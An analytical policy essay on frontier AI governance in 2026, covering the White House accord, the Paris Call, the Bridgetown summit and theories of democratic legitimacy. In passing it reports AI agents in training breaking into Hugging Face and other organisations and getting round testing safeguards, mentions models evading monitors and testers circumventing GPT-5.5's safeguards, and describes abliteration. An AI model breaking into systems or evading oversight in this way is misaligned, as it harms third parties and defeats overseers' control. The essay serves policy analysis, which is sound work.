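The one-page accord describes four "layers of controls and audits" for every company that trains and deploys frontier models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes each layer. The first mentions alignment, which means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

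| Layer | What the company undertakes | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; make sure models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run and what results are acceptable |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that any problems are fixed | Who is on the team and how it works |
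| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls operate as intended | Which auditor to hire and which method to use |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Whether to publish the findings |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practice. The accord has no legal force and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Unlike the Seoul commitments, which oblige companies to hold back a dangerous model in extreme cases, none of the four layers includes such an obligation.

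The external audit is the most useful of the four promises, because every signatory accepted some outside scrutiny. But the auditor only has to judge whether the controls operate as intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that no government appoints the auditor and that the companies have not agreed on a single testing method.

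Two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had already released a stricter draft bill in June. It would require frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by the government. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and whether it followed its own policy. The draft did not force companies to act on the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan said a later version would. The draft would also stop states for three years from passing their own laws on the development of AI models, which made it controversial.

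The accord originally had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and announced one. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Outsiders can now check whether companies meet these dates, but the companies still choose the auditors.

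### A government's pact or the companies'?

The accord comes close to being industry-led. Zuckerberg had the idea and drafted the text, and each company decided whether to sign and will carry out the promises itself. But the White House chose the lunch guests, officials influenced the wording, and the administration later helped set dates. Trump's signature made the accord look more like government policy than its contents justify.

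President Biden had obtained similar promises from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). As with the new accord, the government announced the promises and the companies were responsible for keeping them. The companies' later disclosures suggested that they had only partly kept them.

Calling the accord "voluntary" also needs some qualification. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and that Altman told staff the government would approve customers one by one. Concern about cyberattacks had already held up Anthropic's Fable 5 that month. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that would let the government suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that signed in September therefore knew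 that the government could interfere with their work and might soon have more power to do so.

A voluntary accord can also help companies influence later laws. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn that a weak national standard written by the industry could be as harmful as none, particularly if it overrode stronger state laws. They recall that when campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, Washington State instead passed a Microsoft-backed law with optional audits. If Congress copied the accord into law, Meta would be subject to rules that Zuckerberg drafted.

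All six signatories are American, and no foreign government took part. A user in Kenya may be safer if the companies keep their promises, but neither she nor her government had a say in those promises, and nobody has to show either of them an auditor's report.

### What companies did, and what outsiders found

Companies acted much faster than governments usually can. The accord had six signatures about a week after it was first discussed at a dinner, while the UN Dialogue first met ten months after its founding resolution. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, and paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired results. In November Anthropic delayed the training of its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to an Ars Technica report in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI then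 repeated the call for a slower pace but did not commit to specific measures. No international forum had the power to order any of these pauses.

By November, outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, but Amodei was not content with voluntary steps and proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole.

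The record on disclosure is more mixed. On 30 July Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The disclosure was voluntary, but it came after the attack on Hugging Face had become public and about three months after some of the incidents.

Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then let METR investigate and published its own report on 26 August.

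Outside testers have also found faults that a company missed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers it had engaged confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final version, so it could not say whether the fix worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do. Under the White House accord, a company's auditor might check such a fix, but the company doesn't have to wait for the result before releasing the model.

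A company can also leave the accord or rewrite its own policy without breaking the law. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it still delayed a training run in November. It made both decisions itself, and the people they would affect had no vote in either.

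## September to November 2026: company heads and governments at the same table

Over nine weeks in autumn 2026, governments sent demands to AI companies, heard from their chief executives at the UN Security Council, signed a declaration with some of them in Paris and met them again in Barbados. Company heads had a different role at each of these four international events. The White House accord dates from the same weeks but involved only one government.

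| Event | Host or author | What companies did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Norway and Finland | Received demands | Signed the text |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | The Council | Briefed members, without a vote | Heard the briefings |
| Paris Call, 9 November | France | Signed the text | Signed the same text |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | The UN and Barbados | Took part in the discussion | Took part; the two hosts issued the final appeal |

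### Three sets of demands

Norway and Finland published their appeal two days before the Security Council met. The official version, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists leaders of 20 states and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. That describes the attack on Hugging Face, although they named no company. They made separate demands on three groups:

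- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
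- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The demand on companies is the most specific of the three, but only a government can make an unwilling company test its models. The signatories did not promise to pass a law requiring this.

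The proposed institution would go further than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations. For states to meet when a model crosses a threshold, they would have to agree on the threshold, and someone would have to tell them when a model crossed it. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. The leaders only asked UN members to explore the idea, which leaves both problems for later.

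Most of the September signatories have little authority over the companies they addressed. Companies from six countries signed the Seoul commitments, and only two of those countries, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, were on the September list. The other four, the United States, China, France and South Korea, were absent, as was Britain. But the list was more varied than the small group that negotiated at Seoul, and included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Türkiye.

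More governments joined later, and by about 20 November 32 states and the European Commission supported the call, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, which attributes the count to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology. Published accounts conflict on when France joined. It was not on the list of 21 September. In the Paris declaration of 9 November, President Macron credited the call with helping to prepare the ground, but this does not show that France had signed it.

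AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the effects of automated decisions, objected that governments should enforce existing law instead. This is a fair criticism of the European signatories. Eight of the original 20 states belong to the European Union, and von der Leyen's Commission can already demand access to general-purpose models and fine a company that refuses, so she was asking companies for something she could partly compel. The objection has less force for Kenya, which has no such power, and European law cannot bring American and Chinese officials together in an emergency.

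Canada signed a call for stronger oversight of AI without offering a clear plan for it. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked his AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

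### The Security Council and a line between Washington and Beijing

On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council the next day. Bengio addressed the same meeting.

Altman said that laboratories alone must not decide how the technology develops. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had published his plan for slower progress, and two of its three steps need help from governments. So the heads of two competing companies were inviting governments to take part in decisions that the companies still made themselves.

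Bengio replied that the race to build more powerful systems is a choice, whereas companies usually describe it as a constraint that their competitors impose. Both descriptions can be correct, because no single company can end the race, but the governments of the United States and China could each restrain the developers on their own territory and have chosen not to. The disagreement matters for who should act. If nobody can control the competition, the best that companies can do is make their models safer as they go, but if it results from decisions, the people who made them owe others a justification.

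Formally, the Security Council is the most powerful body in which company heads have discussed AI. Its 15 members can make decisions that bind every state in the UN, which the General Assembly cannot. But the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain can each veto a decision, so the United States and China, which have the most frontier developers, could each block any rule for their companies. Altman and Amodei attended as advisers and had no vote.

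Two days after that meeting, the United States announced a more practical step, following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The United States said both sides had agreed on the name. China's statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term, according to Reuters.

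Suppose that agents in training at an American company break into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing may not know at first whether it was an accident or an attack by the American government. A call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But Washington can't call until someone in the United States has noticed, and in July OpenAI took four days from Hugging Face's announcement to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

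The American government had voted against the appointments to the UN's scientific panel, yet it agreed to this channel for exchanging information with its main rival. It seems to accept coordination with one government whose cooperation it needs, and to reject bodies in which many governments might constrain it. Other countries benefit from a lower risk of conflict between the two, but they take no part in the exchange. If the same agents had damaged a hospital in Kenya, the Kenyan government would still have had to learn of it from the company, the press or one of the two governments.

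### What the Paris signatories promised

Macron held his meeting on 9 November at the Élysée Palace, with many participants joining by video. About 50 people took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They included leaders from eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and officials from the UN and the OECD. Executives of seven companies attended, including Altman, Amodei and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI. Bengio, other researchers and people from civil society also took part. The meeting continued talks that leaders and company heads had begun at the G7 summit in Evian in June.

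The French presidency presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made commitments at Seoul, but in their own document. The Paris Call was new in that heads of government and heads of companies signed the same text.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) assigns some duties to a single group and others to policymakers, developers and researchers together. Government.nl has published the full text.

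| Group | Firmer promises | Softer ones |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; build mechanisms to shut down operations within their control, including during training and internal use | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; work on a governance structure with independent oversight |
| Policymakers | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Recognise that laws need to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders |
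| Researchers | None of their own | None of their own |
| All three | Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks; share information and early warnings | Explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold test results, risk assessments and the methods that testers use to attack a model. The British institute's 2024 results did not name the models or give comparable scores. If the new results do, a health ministry that cannot test models itself could use them to choose between two products. But the signatories did not say who decides which findings are sensitive.

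The shutdown promise is relevant to the July attack on Hugging Face because it covers unreleased models. But a way to stop the agents would have helped only once OpenAI knew what they were doing, so the promise depends on the early-warning system that the signatories, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, have yet to build.

The companies gave up less on evaluation. The September call had demanded "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. The Paris text adds that evaluation should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives outsiders a few days with a nearly finished model can keep doing so.

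Developers also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique for altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can apply this technique, and the company that released the model cannot recall the copies. Several signatories publish open models, which may be why the text also mentions the benefits of openness for research and imposes no duty to prevent such changes.

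The promise with the most legal weight commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. For Mistral AI, which is French, the relevant authority is probably the EU's AI Office. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the home authority is American, and the US government did not sign. If it sets no such standards, the promise will apply to those companies only where they sell in countries that have their own.

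Governments also promised to protect employees from legal or professional retaliation if they report systemic risks on reasonable grounds. A researcher in Paris or Toronto could benefit if France and Canada follow through. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States. A reporting channel in Norway or Finland could receive their reports but could not stop an American employer from dismissing them.

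Researchers have the smallest role. They share in the joint promises, but they gained no right to enter a laboratory, obtain data or publish their findings without the company's consent.

### Promises without limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Paris Call for lacking enforcement and shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Two companies could both install a shutdown mechanism, but one might stop a training run at the first sign that a model is evading its monitors, while the other carries on until the model has broken into an outside system. Both would have kept their promise, because the text contains no rule for when to use the mechanism.

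In this respect the Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to choose a threshold. A defender could answer that the common framework might eventually include shared limits, and that governments and companies were more likely to write them together than apart. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the promises and no sanctions for breaking them, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

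Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a related complaint in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He called the declaration's contents "what we need" but expected them to fail without regulators to follow them up, because voluntary standards had failed before. The uneven record of the Seoul signatories supports his point about monitoring. It also provides some evidence that voluntary commitments can work, since most of the signatories published the document they had promised although nobody compelled them to.

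Official versions of the text differ on whether they mention verification. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agreed that they urgently needed results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch version matches it, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification". The sentence is in the introduction, so the difference alters no commitment, but the French and Canadian versions give different accounts of what the meeting agreed.

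### Who signed, and who only attended

The official lists differ too. Canada's list, dated 9 November, names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

At least one of those additions is wrong. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his country had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The nine states on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders attended the meeting, so somebody may have confused the two groups. Six is the safest count of signatories on the day itself. It is unclear whether Britain and Sierra Leone signed then, later or not at all.

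The total had grown by 23 November, when Macron spoke in a video message of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

| Date in November 2026 | Source of the count | States | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Prime Minister of Canada | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | Government.nl | 9, including Japan | 9 | None listed |
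| About 20 | Gill, in Head Topics | 17 | 10 | Not given |
| 23 | Macron, in dpa-AFX | 18 leaders | 11 leaders | Not given |

The last two rows may not conflict, because the list was still open and a count of leaders can be higher than a count of states. For example, Finland's president and prime minister had both signed the September call.

Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also reports. Six companies had signed the White House accord less than six weeks earlier, but of those only Anthropic and OpenAI were on the first Paris list. Microsoft had not signed the accord but joined in Paris. A company's willingness to sign evidently depends on who else is signing and what the text contains, and its promise in one forum is little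 guide to what it will do in the next.

The ten companies on the Canadian list also cover less of the frontier than their number suggests. Only five of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had signed the Seoul commitments. Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. Their support may help with incident reports and open models, but it does not make up for Google's absence.

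Some of the parties have financial ties. Shortly before the meeting, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere. It is also funding the research of Bengio, whose organisation, LawZero, is one of the four civil society signatories, along with SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. Such ties are common in a small field and do not show that anyone signed because of the money, but they mean that a government, a company and a research group can appear on the list as three separate supporters when one of them finances the other two. No trade union, consumer body or human rights group was on the list.

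### Guterres's framework

A small group wrote the Paris text, though it was open to any government. Two weeks later, António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for a wider group. The UN had expected about 150 participants. More than 250 attended in person or online, from governments, technology companies, safety bodies, universities and civil society, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* by the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026).

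Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. Far fewer countries can act on those concerns. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. If AI agents escape from a laboratory in California and attack a ministry in a low-income country, there may be nobody there to detect the attack.

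Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, but reports of his different speeches vary on what he asked states to do and how soon. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that he urged them to develop the framework "within the next year" and back it with "independent and credible oversight". The allAfrica report *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which covers his closing remarks, says he asked them to begin discussions.

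Gill had said beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. In his opening speech, Guterres said he did not assume one model would suit everybody, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He wanted countries to use comparable assessments and the same terms, learn from one another's serious incidents, and be able to test AI in local conditions. At the closing press conference, he said governments should report near misses as well as incidents, according to Xinhua.

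Countries have a practical reason to test models locally. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN scientific panel, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A laboratory in Pretoria or Bridgetown is better placed to find such faults than a developer that tests mainly in English.

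It remains unclear what "oversight" would mean in a framework that regulates nobody. An overseer could compare what countries and companies report and publish the gaps, but it could not order a developer to open its records. Its powers would be close to those the scientific panel already has, unless states gave it a right of access that they denied the panel. The September call was bolder on this point because it at least mentioned an institution that could make verification possible.

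Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to defend a deadline that somebody else set.

### Money, weapons and the two largest powers

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The two hosts issued it as a political appeal, which the participants did not negotiate. They urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has proposed a fund for this purpose that aims for about $3 billion in initial pledges. Berliner Zeitung found that the Call to Action named no donors and contained no firm promises of money.

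The UN had planned for no negotiated outcome. This spared the hosts a fight over wording and let them publish an appeal on the day, but nobody can say which of the governments in the room agreed with it. A senior American diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Gill, who helped organise the Bridgetown summit, knew of this difficulty when he planned it. In an article with Renata Dwan, he had pointed out that neither country supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety. That is true of the September call and the Paris text, although both countries did agree to the Bletchley Declaration.

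Military AI was not on the agenda, but Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons and warned that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had just been extended to 2028. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a peace declaration at a summit in Shenzhen that autumn, but according to a headline on Head Topics, it was symbolic and brought no arms control deal.

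Guterres complained more broadly that power is moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are not equipped for it. Mottley agreed, and thought that only governments willing to legislate could limit this concentration of power. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the companies' side by video. He conceded that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but said it needed to spread more quickly, especially in the Global South.

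Smith's two statements are hard to combine. Faster adoption could bring better diagnoses and harvests to people who lack them, and many governments want it. It would also bring unsafe models sooner to countries that have hardly anyone to test them. Microsoft gains from adoption whichever effect is larger. A country with few testers would do best to expand its testing along with its use of AI, which is where the fund's lack of donors does the most harm.

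### A switch for the buyer, a condition for the seller

Mottley asked what a small state should be able to demand. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs a way to switch a system off. She also said that the right to tell a supplier "no more" must be a condition of purchase.

Her two demands cover different cases. A shut-off right in a contract applies to what the government has bought. If a chatbot in the tax office started to leak records, officials could stop it without waiting for the company to agree that something is wrong. They would need another way to run the tax office in the meantime, or shutting the chatbot off would be too disruptive. The right doesn't help against an attack from abroad by an agent Barbados never bought. For that case she needs liability, which would let the bank recover its losses and give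 the developer a reason to prevent them.

In the Paris Call, developers promised to be able to shut down operations within their own control, whereas Mottley wants the customer to decide on a shutdown. On liability, the Paris governments recognised that the law must deal with harm that crosses borders, but they proposed no rule and no court. A Barbadian bank would probably still have to sue in the United States and prove which company's agents had attacked it.

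Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a supplier could refuse Mottley's terms and lose little business. In his message to the summit, Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, which would give demands like Mottley's more force. If all the states that had signed by then applied this condition, Google and Meta would have to sign or lose customers in all of them. The condition would also apply earlier than ordinary product rules do, because a developer that wanted to sell in France would have to accept a shutdown duty that covers its unreleased models.

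The plan has serious weaknesses as it stands. The condition only requires companies to agree to principles, not to follow them. Google could sign, give evaluators the access it considers appropriate, and sell as before. France would also struggle to impose such a condition alone, because it shares a single market with 26 other countries, most of which were not on the first list. The American government has said since the previous Paris summit that it will not accept foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. It might respond with tariffs or by delaying access to the newest models.

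Macron's condition would also turn the Paris Call from a voluntary text, which companies could ignore, into one that their access to customers depends on. The signatories who wrote it would then be making rules for others, and an invitation to the Élysée doesn't give them enough authority to do that.

### The next hosts

Britain and Japan have offered to take the discussion further. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the Paris meeting by video that he wanted AI at the forefront of the G20 when Britain holds its presidency in 2027. He offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and linked cooperation on risks to benefits such as treatments for cancer and dementia. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the same meeting that Japan intended to host an international AI summit as soon as possible. She called international cooperation indispensable but stressed that countries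 might supervise models in different ways.

The G20 would bring together most of the governments that matter for frontier AI. Its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa, the European Union and the African Union. But it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep any binding limit out of its texts. Burnham could make more progress on narrower matters that already interest both countries, such as common definitions of a serious incident. The two will need those definitions for their bilateral channel anyway, and the other members could then use them too.

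## Who has the right to decide: the arguments against the record

The G20, the UN, the Paris signatories and the leading developers could each do more to oversee frontier AI, but their plans partly conflict. The plans rest on a few older arguments about who is entitled to make decisions that other people have to live with.

### Those affected should have a say

Many democratic theorists start from the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains its appeal: a person without a say in decisions that shape her life is at the mercy of forces she can barely control. Applied to frontier AI, the argument is short:

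- People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.
- Decisions to train or release a frontier model can significantly affect people in every country.
- So people in every country should have a say in those decisions.

The political theorists Fung and Gray observe that a democracy based on territory gives outsiders no way to protect their interests, even when its decisions affect them deeply. For example, a Barbadian who loses her savings to an AI agent from California cannot vote in California.

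Nobody knows who a decision affects until someone has made it. A farmer in Malawi may never notice a model that a company keeps in its laboratory, but if the company releases it, criminals may use it to empty her mobile-money account. Her right to take part in the choice can't depend on which option wins. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) concludes from this reasoning that a vote should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything.

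Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, partly answers this by separating who votes from what they vote on. He argues that in an ideal world anyone could vote, but the logic of democracy would still restrict what voters may decide. Similarly, people worldwide could have a say only over frontier models whose failure might spread across borders, while each country decides on systems such as its own tax office's chatbot. People can also have a say in several ways, and Goodin's earlier article mentions expressing opinions, adding up votes and deliberating together. People could express opinions through the 1,500 written submissions to the UN Dialogue, but these gave nobody a vote.

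If people did vote, their votes might not all count the same. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that gives a person's vote more weight if the decision affects her more than it affects others. Under another rule, which they credit to Goodin and Tanasoca, everyone has the same total voting power and chooses how to spread it over different decisions. Either rule would produce a very different body from the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. Low-income countries might get more weight in a vote on models that can hack, because they have few teams to deal with computer attacks, and less in a vote on chip subsidies.

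Equal votes may even make a rule illegitimate if some states have much more at stake than others. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, thinks the philosopher Thomas Christiano's views imply this. For Lefkowitz, the real advantage of Christiano's alternative to global democracy is that states can choose whether to join an agreement. That freedom protects a state from a bad trade deal, but it offers much less protection from frontier AI, because an escaped AI agent can attack a country that stayed out of the agreement as easily as one that joined.

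### Public authority should answer to voters

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that good results alone do not make AI governance legitimate. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties it would need to be legitimate.

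Their reasoning can be extended to companies. Whoever decides which dangers a whole population must live with exercises a kind of public authority, which is legitimate only if the people under it can hold them to account. The public cannot vote out the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic, so those boards should not make the final decision.

Comparing AI developers to car makers is a better argument for regulating developers than for leaving them alone. A developer could reply that it governs nobody and only sells a product, as a car maker does, and that cars also put strangers in danger. But car makers work within safety rules set by legislatures and public agencies, and a regulator can order a recall.

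Democratic control of a worldwide body is harder to arrange. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the world has no political structure through which people everywhere could control global institutions, and no global public that regularly debates common problems. Democracy also needs a free press and checks on officials, which many countries lack. National democracy already exists, but Congress and the European Parliament answer to their own voters. A fully democratic American law could therefore protect Americans and leave people in Barbados unprotected.

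### Those with the knowledge should decide

The case for experts rests on how hard the subject is. Few people can tell whether a model could break into a power grid, and a wrong answer could be disastrous. Therefore, the argument goes, the people who can tell should decide what happens to the model.

This conclusion goes further than the premises support, because knowing how large a risk is doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much of it others should bear. A more modest conclusion would be that public bodies should set the limits and experts should judge whether a model has crossed them. Even then, the two jobs would overlap. If a legislature set the limit at "serious cyberattacks without human help", testers would have to decide whether a model that needed one hint had crossed it.

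Many of the people who know most about frontier models also work for the companies that build them. Critics therefore worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Companies bring more staff and information to a negotiation than almost anyone else, and they often gain from weak rules. If that influence is hard to resist, rule-makers should keep companies out of the negotiations. The White House accord shows why critics worry. Zuckerberg drafted it, and it lets each company choose its own auditor.

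Keeping companies out could also leave governments without information they need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that until shortly before he wrote, governments learned of new frontier models only when companies announced them or chose to give notice. Officials who know so little may forbid harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

Both sides have a point, but about different roles. A government needs information from companies, but it can get that without letting them write the rules. The law requires companies to give tax offices detailed accounts, for example, but this doesn't give them a right to set the tax rate. The Élysée's text of the Paris Call says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. That is a good reason to involve companies, but it doesn't settle what their role should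 be.

Compulsory disclosure works only if somebody can tell when an answer is incomplete. Buchanan and Keohane suggest relying on many independent groups that each know something different. Insiders know more than outsiders, but they can't predict what outsiders will piece together, or when, so they have a reason to behave well. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty". Something similar happened when Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did.

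### A few capable states can act sooner

A dangerous AI ability can appear within months, while nearly 200 governments may need years to agree on anything binding. On this argument, the handful of governments with legal authority over almost all frontier developers should act without waiting for the rest.

Belfield thinks the structure of the industry makes this practical. International rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three firms. By comparison, each item on the nuclear exporters' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes that national regulators require a risk assessment before a large training run and later use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a release. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national rules. Countries could import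 advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulatory system.

His plan depends heavily on the United States, because a small group of states can act quickly only if its most important member wants to. When he wrote in September 2024, an order by President Biden required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration has since delayed individual models, without general rules on when it will do so.

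The chip ban would also fall on countries that had no part in designing it. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak state would suffer so much outside the World Trade Organization that joining is hardly voluntary, so its consent does little to justify the rules. A country that must accept certification or go without chips is in the same position.

Supporters could answer that a country with no frontier developers is safer under a rule it did not write than under no rule. That argument is convincing for an emergency decision to hold back a dangerous model for a few weeks. It is much less convincing for a lasting limit on who may own advanced chips, because there is time to consult the countries that would be denied them.

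### Self-regulation in the shadow of the state

Abbott and Snidal, writing on voluntary schemes, use the idea of a "shadow of the state", meaning that companies regulate themselves because they expect a law if they don't. Restraint is costly, so a developer will cut corners unless it faces something worse, such as stricter law that a government can credibly threaten. This would mean that self-regulation works only where such a government exists.

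Events since Seoul fit this argument fairly well. During 2025 and 2026, several developers weakened their promises to pause while the American government campaigned against regulation. But competition between developers also intensified in those years and may explain the change just as well.

Organizations can cooperate without the threat of a law. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings, and network operators share one system of internet addresses, because each participant benefits. The threat matters when a company would profit from breaking a promise, such as a promise to delay a model.

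The threat of a strong law can also lead companies to write a weak code to head it off. Legislators can reduce that danger by keeping their power to act after the code is in place. The pause on state laws in Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would remove part of the threat, so the signatories of the White House accord would have less to fear if they audited themselves leniently.

### A standard that asks for less than democracy

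*The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a paper critical of Buchanan and Keohane, describes a widening gap between the power of international institutions and the justification of their right to govern. Buchanan and Keohane tried to close the gap with what they call the Complex Standard. It is stricter than the consent of states and less demanding than worldwide democracy. An institution meets it under these conditions:

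- **Consent.** Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution, though a few may stay out.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides something people could not otherwise get, and no practical alternative would do much better.
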